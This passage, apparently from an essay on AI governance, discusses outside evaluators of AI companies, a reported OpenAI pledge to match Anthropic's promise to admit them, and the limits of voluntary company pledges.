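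**Outside evaluators** are the least formal of these checks and possibly the most useful, depending on what the companies let them read. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) that Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's September 2026 promise to admit them. An evaluator who only tests models will learn what they can do and how well their safeguards work. One who can also read the messages about a release date could discover, for example, that the safety team had two weeks less to work because of a competitor's announcement. The evaluator would still need permission to tell the public. A company can also withdraw a voluntary pledge, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.
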